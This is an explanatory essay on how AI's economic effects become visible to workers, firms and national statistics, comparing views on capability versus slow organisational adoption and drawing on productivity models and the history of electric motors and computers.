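# When AI Becomes Noticeable to Workers and Firms, and How Its Spread Through the Economy Is Measured

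## What it means for AI to be noticed at work

Artificial intelligence (AI) spreads through the economy as workers and firms start using AI systems, change how they work, and end up producing more, or producing in different ways or with different people. The systems that matter most here are large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text that answer questions and write documents and computer code. They increasingly work as agents, carrying out multi-step jobs on a computer without a person directing each step. The two leading sellers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

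AI capabilities have advanced much faster than their measured effects on the economy. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, he had expected a top score of 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. Todd and most other forecasters had also expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were correct.

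### The basic terms

A *task* is a unit of work within a job, such as drafting a contract clause. Researchers usually take their lists of tasks from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes what people in each occupation do. *Capability* is what an AI system can do when someone tests it, whether or not any worker has ever used it. *Exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, as judged by whoever scores them, so lawyers can have high exposure even in a firm where nobody has used AI. *Adoption* is whether a given firm or worker uses AI at all. *Depth of use* is how much of an adopter's work involves AI, measured in hours, tasks or business functions. *Diffusion* is the spread of adoption and depth through the economy over time. *Automation* means that AI does a task in place of a person, and *augmentation* means that a person still does the task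 with AI's help.

Headlines often confuse these measures. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) cites a study in which 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most of them used it rarely, so AI use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, and the estimated gain in labour productivity (output per hour worked) was only 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The estimate assumes that an hour of work with AI produces about a quarter more than an hour without it, as dividing the gain by the share of hours shows.

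A job's exposure to AI can also fail to predict what happens to that job. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outdo them within five years. Forecasters now project that radiology will grow for decades. Narayanan knows of no identified ability at which radiologists still beat AI that would explain the projected growth, and he suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

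### The chain from a test to a visible effect

For AI to become noticeable at work, five things have to happen:

1. An AI system does a task in a test.
2. A product built on the system does the task reliably in a real workplace.
3. Firms and workers adopt the product.
4. They reorganise the work around it.
5. Somebody sees a difference, whether in their own day, in a firm's accounts or in national statistics.

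Good test results don't always mean that an AI system will be useful at work. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the exam rewards recalled knowledge, while preparing a legal filing has no single correct answer. They also describe an older kind of AI, a sepsis prediction tool from the hospital software company Epic. The tool looked accurate when Epic validated it but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which nobody can know in advance.

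Products that work can also go unused. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reported in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used a "thinking" model, which works through a problem before answering, on any given day. OpenAI had by then offered such models for almost a year. Use rose sharply after OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches between models automatically, so users no longer had to make a choice that most had never made. Once people adopt a technology, reorganising work around it can take even longer. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them.

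### Who would notice, and what they would see

"Noticeable" means different things to different observers. A worker may notice a change in her hours, pay or tasks. Her tasks probably change first, with less drafting and more checking of drafts. If AI saves her two hours a week and she spends them rechecking her work, it has changed her week without changing her employer's output. Effects on hiring are hard for individuals to see, because a graduate who finds no vacancy cannot tell whether AI was the reason.

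A firm looks at output, cost and headcount, which need not move together. If AI makes a service cheaper to provide, the firm may sell more of it and hire staff, or sell the same amount with fewer people. Statisticians have the hardest job because they must separate AI's effect from everything else that moves national figures. Labour productivity in rich countries typically grows by one or two per cent a year. A gain of 0.875 percentage points would be large by comparison, but a gain of 0.125 would be too small to distinguish from ordinary revisions to the data. AI can therefore transform a worker's job without having a detectable effect on national statistics.

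### The case that the models lack the necessary abilities

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, places the break early in the chain. He calls the appeal to slow diffusion "cope", a comforting excuse for models that can't do what most jobs require. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Most jobs consist of many small judgements that depend on one particular workplace and change from day to day. Patel tells of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that he could easily train a model for that. Patel's answer is that it doesn't pay to build a training pipeline for every such micro-task in every laboratory, and a human worker doesn't need one.
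2. Current models can't pick up such skills on the job. The AI companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or Excel, which would be pointless if the models could soon learn such things by themselves.
3. An AI that did learn like a person would be easier to take on than a person. It could read a company's messages and files in minutes, and an employer could copy one that had already proved itself, with none of the risk of a bad hire.
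4. Firms hire people all the time, so they would spend trillions of dollars a year on such an AI.
5. They spend a tiny fraction of that.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Patel supports it with a comparison quoted from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who says that highly skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants join an economy immediately, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be able to do whatever they do. Byrnes (2025) defines AGI in *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* as a system that can autonomously do the kinds of things ambitious adults do, such as founding companies and learning new skills, and he stresses that no such system exists yet. The comparison therefore describes what would happen if AGI existed. Patel reasons from it in reverse, concluding that AI is not yet like skilled people because it has not joined firms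 the way they do.

The inference is sound, but it proves less than Patel wants. Institutions do delay capable newcomers. A foreign surgeon, for example, may be fully capable on the day she lands and still wait years for a licence. And if today's models can't replace a whole worker, that doesn't explain why a firm would leave them unused on the tasks they already do well.

### The case that organisations set the pace

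Narayanan and Kapoor's first premise is that a technology's benefits and harms arrive when people use it, even if a laboratory developed it much earlier. They separate invention (new AI methods), innovation (products built on those methods), adoption (the decision to use one) and diffusion (the wider social process). A review of their work in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives an example from law. A new language model is an invention, a better legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms take up the tool in large numbers.

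The second premise is that every stage has its own speed limit. Narayanan sets the stages out with the instruments that measure them:

| Stage | Example | Usual measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which test how much a tool helps professionals | Capability runs ahead of reliability |
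| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users have to learn the tool |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

The third premise is that the stages also feed back into each other. Developers improve a product by watching it in use, and they can't hurry where mistakes have serious consequences. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades of driving, collecting data and improving. In office work, much of what people know has never been written down, and firms are reluctant to share what has. The feedback loop may therefore have to run separately in each industry, or even in each organisation. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that large economic effects will take decades, and that a sudden leap in AI methods would not change that timeline much.

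### How each side answers the other

Both accounts hold that most work depends on knowledge that exists only inside a particular firm. Patel sees the problem as the models' inability to learn this knowledge, while Narayanan and Kapoor see it as a fact about firms, which any developer has to work through one at a time. If a model could learn on the job, Patel expects that firms would adopt it faster than they hire people. Narayanan and Kapoor would still expect safety rules, liability and old habits to slow its adoption.

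Their guide, which came out before Patel's essay, answers the general objection directly. They predict slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so in their view neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the thesis. They also find that AI tends to speed up the parts of a workflow that weren't the bottleneck, because earlier software had already made those parts fast. A weakness of this position is that the thesis is hard to test against news about AI itself, since only the record of AI's use and its effects can count against it.

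In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive about the charge that talk of slow diffusion is "cope". Amodei, whose company sells AI, replied that diffusion is very real and doesn't come only from the models' limits. His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Developers can set it up with very little effort, yet individuals and start-ups adopt such tools many months before large companies, which have to complete legal, security and compliance reviews and then roll the tool out to staff. This is better evidence than the immigrant comparison, because both groups use the same product and its abilities can't explain the difference. But the lag is only months, and Amodei expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, so he also disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor.

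*AI as Normal Technology* has drawn objections. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that a survey of adults misses the AI that companies build into their own software, and probably the heaviest individual users. It adds that smartphones and search engines, which spread within years, are a fairer comparison than the personal computer. The essay grants that Narayanan and Kapoor "might be completely right about diffusion", and mainly disputes their claim that AI is normal. *Lab vs. Life* reports a different objection, about the feedback loop, that some abilities, such as writing code, may be easier to develop in the laboratory, without waiting for each version to spread. This objection bears more closely on the dispute, because coding is also where the money has come from.

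### Revenue as a test of usefulness

Patel's fifth premise, which quickly became outdated, was that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000) short of knowledge workers' wages, which he put at tens of trillions of dollars a year. The gap was closer to three orders of magnitude even then. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue, or run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year), of $30 billion at the start of 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), and $30 trillion in wages would be a thousand times that.

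By July 2026 the two companies had reached $100 billion, according to Todd, who takes the figure from Epoch AI, the research group that also published You and Bye. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. Anthropic alone had reached about $81 billion by 31 October, according to the securities filing covered in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The best recent figure for OpenAI is rougher. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, puts it at roughly $70 billion for November. The combined total is about $150 billion, which narrows the gap to $30 trillion to a factor of 200.

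Patel expected revenue in the hundreds of billions by 2030, along with significant progress in models' ability to learn from experience. Two companies have come close to the bottom of that range in under a year. Either the models improved faster than he expected, or much paid work never needed the ability he thought they lacked.

The timing supports Patel's broader view that use follows ability. You and Bye suggest that coding agents crossed a critical threshold around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and Anthropic's revenue run rate then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Firms can't have reorganised themselves in three months, so the change was mostly in the tool. Still, new tools spread more easily in programming than almost anywhere else, because a developer can often start alone and run the code to see whether it works. We can't infer from rapid uptake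 there how quickly a hospital or an insurer would adopt AI.

Revenue is also an awkward measure of labour. A system that does $10,000 worth of work for $100 adds only $100 to its maker's sales, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that the price of a task tends to collapse once a machine can do it. AI revenue could therefore stay far below wages even if the models could do most knowledge work. Revenue can also overstate what AI contributes, because firms may pay for tools that do little for them. One objection in the online discussion of *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* is that the growth so far is also consistent with an investment bubble, or with useful but narrow applications. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* that Anthropic warned in its own filing that growth may slow sharply. Revenue does show that customers are buying, which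 is the third step of the chain, but it doesn't directly measure the fourth or fifth.

### What each explanation predicts

If AI use is limited mainly by what the models can't do, it should jump within months whenever they become good enough at a kind of work, in old firms as well as new ones. It should stay low wherever the work depends on knowledge of one particular firm, however long the tools have been on sale. The main complaint from workers who try AI and give it up should be that it got things wrong, and tests on real work should reveal failures that exam-style benchmarks miss.

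If slow organisations were the cause, the evidence would look different. Tools that pass realistic tests would go unused for years, and firms with access to the same model would differ widely, with small and lightly regulated ones ahead. The largest gains would go to firms that had reorganised their work, and would come some time after they first adopted AI. Use would also keep growing even if the models stopped improving, as You and Bye expect revenue would for a while.

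A weak national productivity figure fits both explanations, and so does a survey in which many people use AI for a few minutes a day. Studies can separate the two explanations by holding the firms constant and following them as the models improve, or by holding the model constant and comparing different firms that have it.

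## Why large gains on single tasks can mean small gains for the economy

If AI halves the time a lawyer needs to draft a contract clause, the economy becomes only slightly more productive, because contract drafting is a tiny part of its output. Economic theory gives several reasons why a large gain on one task becomes a smaller gain in national output. Most of the estimates are of *total factor productivity* (TFP), which is output relative to labour and capital combined. TFP growth is the part of output growth that extra workers, hours and machines don't explain.

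### Hulten's theorem

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved that when an activity becomes cheaper, the economy's total factor productivity (TFP) rises by roughly the percentage saving times the activity's share of total spending. If bookkeeping accounts for 1% of spending and becomes 20% cheaper, TFP rises by about 0.2%.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to AI. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on them, for the United States over ten years:

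1. AI could affect tasks that make up about 20% of the economy. This figure comes from exposure scores.
2. Using AI would pay on about 23% of those tasks within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of the economy's tasks.
3. AI saves about 27% of the labour cost of a task. Labour is a little over half of the total cost, so the task becomes about 14.4% cheaper.
4. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66%.

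That is less than 0.07 percentage points a year, too little to detect in national statistics. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the early experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn, and AI may save less on harder ones.

The inputs in steps 2 and 3 are the most out of date. The 27% is the average from two early experiments, one with professionals writing short documents and one with customer-support workers. Both experiments used tools built on OpenAI's GPT-3 family of models, which couldn't carry out long jobs on their own. The 23% comes from a study of an older kind of AI.

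### What is possible and what pays

That study, by Svanberg and co-authors, looked at computer vision, software that interprets images. *The last mile problem in AI*, a Brookings summary by some of the same researchers, explains the reasoning with a small bakery. Bakers check their ingredients by eye, and a vision system could do this instead. Checking food quality is about 6% of a baker's work, so automating it would save a bakery with five bakers, each costing $48,000 a year, about $14,000 a year. A system built for this would cost far more. A large industrial bakery could spread the same cost over many more bakers, and at some size the system becomes cheaper than the labour it replaces.

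"Beyond AI Exposure" identified 414 tasks in the O*NET database that computer vision could take over. It surveyed people who do those tasks about how accurate a system would have to be, estimated the cost of building one, and compared that cost with the workers' pay. Tasks that made financial sense to automate accounted for only 23% of the pay for vision tasks. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. But if vendors sold shared systems to whole industries at competitive prices, the share worth automating would rise to as much as 88%.

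The main objection to applying the 23% figure to today's AI is that language models are already much closer to the shared system. A baker can send a photograph to a general model that millions of other customers also pay for, and customising it may take only a page of instructions. Brookings replies that ready-made models haven't removed the need for customisation in computer vision. Firms using language models still face similar costs when they have to connect the models to their own records or pay someone to check the work. But these costs seem unlikely to rule out three quarters of the tasks, as the costs of custom vision systems did.

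Replacing 23% with 88% in Acemoglu's sum raises the share of affected tasks from 4.6% to 17.6% and the ten-year gain from 0.66% to 2.5%. If AI also saved 54% of the labour cost of each task instead of 27%, the gain would be 5.1%, or about half a percentage point a year. This would be a large change, since TFP normally grows by about 1% a year. Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year. Acemoglu's very small result therefore comes more from his inputs than from the theorem.

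### What the theorem leaves out

Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes. As a task gets cheaper, its share of spending changes, and so does the effect of any further saving on the economy. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) compare the theorem's simple sum with an exact solution in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic. In their middle scenario, the sum gives a gain of 3.2% and the exact solution gives 2.9%. The sum is too high because they assume that cheaper tasks take up a shrinking share of spending. If firms could easily use the cheaper tasks in place of other work, the sum would be too low.

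Acemoglu's sum also covers only savings on existing tasks. It leaves out products that nobody could make before, because they have no earlier cost to compare with. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects most strongly to the omission of AI's effect on research. The essay argues that even a mild change, such as more scientific fields making advances with heavy computation, could double productivity growth.

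Korinek and colleagues include research in their model and find that its effect is small by 2030. If AI makes the economy 5% larger, research spending also grows by about 5%. New ideas then raise TFP by at most 1.05% a year instead of 1.00%, and the benefits take decades to build up. Even in their most extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. But new ideas in the model don't lead to further automation, so they say their figure is probably a lower bound. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode, provided that automation advances fast enough.

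### Bottlenecks

Suppose a job has five steps that take an hour each, and AI makes four of them ten times faster. Those four now take 24 minutes in total and the fifth still takes an hour, so the job takes 84 minutes instead of 300, which is about 3.6 times faster. The fifth step now accounts for 71% of the time, and even if the other four took no time, the job would be only five times faster.

Jones and Tonetti apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They call tasks "weak links" when a firm can't make up for a shortage of one by doing more of another. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily firms can do so. If it is below one, then an unlimited supply of some tasks still leaves total output finite. For tasks that account for a share *s* of GDP, with elasticity *σ*, making them infinitely productive multiplies GDP by:

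(1 / (1 − *s*)) ^ (*σ* / (1 − *σ*))

Software is about 2% of US GDP. With an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2%, and with the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer, by less than 1%. They then suppose that AI does all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP. In that case, GDP rises by 18% with an elasticity of 0.3, rises by 50% with 0.5, and more than triples with 0.75.

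The gain for the economy therefore depends heavily on one number that is hard to measure. Jones and Tonetti's best evidence for a low value comes from computers. Chips now have 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If firms could easily use computing in place of everything else, they would have spent a larger share of their money on it as it got cheaper. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 in their own model and note that estimates range from below one to above one.

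The 18% figure also excludes anything that office workers replaced by AI would produce afterwards, because Jones and Tonetti's calculation holds the output of all other tasks fixed. In reality, many of them would eventually do other work, just as a worker who finishes the five-step job early can start on the next one, and GDP would rise further.

Weak links delay very fast growth but don't rule it out. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of these links. Jones and Tonetti simulate two scenarios. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the current trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040.

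*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI optimists' forecasts to weak links. Some critics accept the mechanism but dispute the timing. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because he expects automation to arrive earlier than Jones is willing to consider. An AI that can do four of a job's five steps today may be able to do the fifth in two years, which would remove the bottleneck. The bottleneck is harder to remove if the fifth step is a court hearing or a drug trial, where the delay has little to do with ability.

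### Reliability in a chain of steps

The space shuttle Challenger was destroyed in 1986 after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed, though nearly everything else on board worked. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones using the accident to explain weak links. The economist Michael Kremer built a model around the same idea in 1993, and *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) credits him with formalizing it. In his O-ring model, a product has value only if every step goes well, so the chances of success at each step are multiplied together.

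The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent that does a long job alone. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes ten steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time. The table also gives the longest job a firm could hand to an agent if the firm needs nine out of ten such jobs done correctly.

| Success on each step | Success over ten steps | Longest job with 90% success |
|---|---|---|
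| 90% | 35% | 1 step |
| 95% | 60% | 2 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 10 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 105 steps |

Raising a tool's success rate on single steps from 95% to 99% makes the longest job it can be used for five times longer, even though the gain looks small on a benchmark of single steps. A tool can therefore seem nearly useless for years and then become useful within a few months, without a sudden leap in the underlying technology. This is one possible reason sales of coding agents rose abruptly in early 2026. It also fits the view that workers notice AI only when it handles real tasks well.

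*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that what AI does in practice also depends partly on the order of the steps in a job. If AI can do three steps in a row, a worker can hand over all three and check the result once, but if those steps are scattered through the job, she has to check and pass on the work each time. AI may therefore benefit two occupations very differently even if it can do the same share of tasks in each. The paper predicts that these differences will grow as AI becomes reliable enough for longer chains of steps.

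Simply multiplying the success rates of each step can understate an agent's reliability, because it assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. Suppose the agent, or a second model, catches four out of five errors and the agent retries those steps once. Success on each step rises from 95% to 98.8%, and success over ten steps rises from 60% to 89%. Errors may also cluster. An agent that fails every step of one job in twenty and does the rest perfectly succeeds on 95% of steps and also on 95% of jobs. Only tests of whole jobs can establish how reliable an agent is. Anthropic made the related argument in its January 2026 Economic Index report that success rates give a more accurate picture of which tasks AI might automate.

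Workers also adapt to AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* cites work by Gans and Goldfarb in which workers move their time to the tasks that AI leaves them. In an O-ring model, this is valuable because doing the remaining steps better raises the value of the whole product. It also means that firms automate little for a while and then automate several tasks at once.

### The productivity J-curve

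Even a reliable tool, used on the right tasks, can make a firm's productivity look worse at first. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains why. A firm that adopts a major new technology also has to redesign its work, train its staff and sort out its data. These changes have lasting value, but company accounts and national statistics mostly don't record them as investment.

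Take an invented firm with 100 workers, each of whom produces $100,000 of output a year:

1. Before it adopts AI, the firm records $10 million of output a year.
2. For two years, ten of the workers stop serving customers and reorganise the firm around AI. The other 90 produce $9 million a year. The firm still employs 100 people, so its measured productivity falls by 10%. The accounts don't show that the ten workers have built an asset that cost $2 million in lost output.
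3. In the third year all 100 return to normal work, and the new methods make each of them 15% more productive. Output rises to $11.5 million, so measured productivity jumps by 28% in a single year.
4. Statisticians credit the whole increase over the original $10 million to higher productivity. But some of it is the return on the $2 million asset, which they never counted. If the asset has to earn 10% a year and loses another 10% of its value each year, that part is $400,000.

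Measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly tracing the letter J. Firms start at different times, so the national curve is smoother. Measured growth is too low while hidden investment is rising quickly, and too high later, when that investment levels off and firms are using what they built.

The theory's weakness is that a firm that wasted two years on a useless AI project would at first record the same 10% fall as one whose project later succeeds, so weak productivity figures aren't evidence that a boom is coming. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate the hidden investment from firms' stock-market values, but those can also rise because investors are too hopeful. The history of earlier technologies gives the theory some support. The size of AI's dip would depend on how much firms must reorganise to use it, and a programmer who installs a coding agent in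 an afternoon has to reorganise very little.

### A model with separate inputs for capability and adoption

Many forecasts of AI's economic effect combine what AI can do and how much people use it in a single number. Korinek and colleagues keep the two apart. Their model has one input for the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect, and another for how often people actually use AI when they do those tasks. The third main input is the productivity gain each time. Labour earns about 60% of income, so in the middle scenario for 2030 the sum is:

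0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

The 0.45 is a logarithm, and corresponds to a productivity gain of 57% on the tasks concerned. The paper sets out three scenarios for the start of 2030:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
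| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario gives almost the same productivity gain as Acemoglu's sum, but it arrives by 2030 instead of taking ten years. GDP rises by more than TFP because AI makes capital more profitable, so investors supply more of it. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 13.8% larger than it would be without AI.

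Capability and adoption affect the model's results only through their product. If AI could affect half of all tasks, as in the extreme scenario, but people used it for only a fifth of them, as in the modest one, it would do 10% of all work. That is less than in the substantial scenario, where AI is much less capable. Because only the product matters, GDP figures can't show whether low capability or slow adoption is limiting AI's effect.

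The model starts from an estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of tasks and people used it for 10% of those, so it was involved in 1.4% of the economy's work. If each of those tasks gained as much as the substantial scenario assumes at the start, TFP would be only about 0.3% higher than without AI. The three scenarios start from the same estimates of capability and adoption, and almost all of the divergence between them comes after 2027. National statistics that show little effect from AI today are therefore compatible with all three, including the extreme one. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek says that the next year or two will show how quickly capability, adoption and the productivity gains are rising.

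Both starting estimates are shaky. The 10% is a judgement based on a Census Bureau survey, in which 18% of firms used AI in late 2025. Those firms employed 32% of workers, but Korinek and colleagues chose a lower number because firms that use AI use it for few of their tasks. The 14% is meant to represent capability, but it comes from records of what people use Claude for. If AI can do a task but hardly anyone has tried it, the task counts as zero, so the 14% partly measures adoption, which the model's equations treat separately.

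The values for 2030 are assumptions, and the paper attaches no probabilities to them. The model also leaves out hidden spending on reorganisation, so it can't produce a J-curve. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lists criticisms from economists who read a draft. Some thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects that are already visible. Some also questioned whether the occupations most exposed to AI will shrink rather than grow.

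## How long earlier technologies took to show up in productivity

The J-curve explains why a firm's productivity may dip before it rises, but not how long the rise takes to appear. Most of the evidence on timing comes from electric motors in American factories and computers in American offices. Both are *general-purpose technologies*, which spread through most of the economy, keep improving and lead to many further inventions.

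### Electric motors in factories

The economic historian Paul David made the electric motor the standard example in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Motors began driving factory machines in about 1883. In 1900 they still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. Owners moved away from this system in stages:

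1. They replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left the rest of the factory alone. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence’s Impact on Productivity Growth*, says that early adopters didn't reorganise their workflows at all.
2. They installed several motors, each turning a shorter shaft for a group of related machines. Engineers called this "group drive". Often the motors were simply an addition to the old equipment.
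3. They gave every machine its own motor, which engineers called "unit drive". Machines no longer had to stand where a shaft could reach them, so owners could arrange them in the order of the work, on a single floor. Buildings became cheaper because the walls no longer had to support heavy shafting, and one department could stop for changes while the others kept running.

The large gains came in the last stage, unit drive. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, found that electricity's energy savings mattered less than the extra output factories got from the same labour and capital. But unit drive worked best in a new building, and most owners had an old one. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the slow pace largely to the fact that scrapping a usable factory was unprofitable. Electricity also stayed fairly expensive until about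 1914–1917, when large power stations brought the price down.

Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year over the same decade, after growing by less than 1% a year for the previous three. This faster growth came about forty years after factories first used electric motors.

Electricity's share of the surge is less certain. David's 1990 article statistically linked about half of the acceleration to growth in electric motor capacity. David and Wright give equal attention to the labour market. Mass immigration from Europe ended, hourly industrial pay rose by 50 to 70% relative to prices within a decade, and employers became choosier in hiring.

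The economist Richard Langlois, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), doubts that electricity was the main cause of the productivity growth. He thinks America's willingness to let new businesses displace old ones better explains why the growth was spread across many sectors. David and Wright see the same breadth as a sign of electricity's influence, since productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries at the same time. Breadth can't settle the matter, because both causes would have affected every industry. David and Wright have somewhat better evidence that industries that electrified more also gained more output from their capital. Comparing individual factories would be a stronger test, but *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) explains that the factory-level records of the national manufacturing census no longer exist, and it uses state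 reports from North Carolina instead.

### Computers and the Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This mismatch became known as the Solow paradox, or productivity paradox.

David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, reports that US labour productivity grew by about 3.1% a year from 1950 to 1972, 1.3% from 1972 to 1988, and 0.8% from 1988 to 1996. Growth recovered to around 2% by the end of the decade. Sytsma notes that most economists now credit the productivity surge of the late 1990s and early 2000s to maturing information technology. The surge came about 15 years after IBM launched its personal computer in 1981, but large firms had owned computers since the 1950s, and counting from then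 makes the delay about forty years.

David sorts the explanations of the delay into three:

- **The statistics missed the gains.** Statisticians struggle to measure better quality, new products and the output of services such as hospitals and law firms. But they always have, so this explains a slowdown only if their errors grew considerably at the same time.
- **Computers were too small a part of the economy to matter.** Daniel Sichel calculated that the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17% a year from 1987 to 1993, and software by about 15%. Hardware earned only about 0.9% of national output and software 0.7%, so together they added roughly 0.26 percentage points a year to growth (0.17 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.7). David accepts that this may be right, but objects that it leaves the collapse of total factor productivity growth unexplained.
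- **The transition takes decades.** David favours this explanation. Firms needed new equipment, skills, forms of organisation and even laws before computers could pay off, and some of what they tried along the way failed.

The late-1990s surge fits David's explanation, but it also fits Sichel's, since computers had by then become a larger part of the economy. Neither explains why productivity growth fell, because the slowdown began before anyone was using PCs. Slow adoption of computers can at most explain why growth took so long to recover.

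### The Goldman Sachs estimate

Elsie Peng, an economist at Goldman Sachs, followed industries over time to estimate how long computers took to raise productivity. She estimated that investment in information and communications technology slightly reduced productivity growth for the first four years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*). The gains became statistically significant only after eight years and peaked at roughly 0.6 percentage points in year twelve.

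The 0.6 points are the estimated effect of raising ICT investment by one percentage point of an industry's capital stock, as Zhao (赵颖, 2026) explains in *从创新到生产力爆发的“时滞”*, a Chinese news report on the same research, so they aren't a gain for the whole economy. The years therefore seem to run from the investment, not from the launch of the PC. For AI, Lichtenberg counts from ChatGPT's release in 2022, which puts the first clear gains around 2030 and the peak around 2034. Counting from the PC's launch in the same way would have put the peak for computers in 1993, in the middle of the worst period in David's figures.

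Peng gives three reasons for the delay. Chips and telecoms equipment stayed expensive until competition increased in the 1990s. The internet and mobile phones weren't very useful until enough people had them. The largest obstacle was the need to reorganise work. Each dollar of hardware needed at least $1.70 of other investment, about two thirds of it in software and databases and the rest in reorganising how people worked. Spending on reorganisation didn't pick up until the mid-1990s. The industries that gained most had spent the most on redesigning their work, and were not necessarily the earliest adopters or the biggest buyers of hardware.

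### Adoption lags across countries

An *adoption lag* is usually the time between a technology becoming usable and its being widely used. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) measures a narrower lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a particular country. Across 15 technologies and 166 countries, this lag averaged 45 years.

Arrival dates are often unrecorded, so the researchers infer them from the later growth in use. As *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) explains, curves of a technology's use over time have much the same shape in every country. A country where the technology arrived later has the same curve shifted to the right, and a country that uses it less intensively has a lower one. A simplified version of the equation is:

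log of use = *a* + *b* × *year* + *c* × log(*year* − *invention year* − *lag*)

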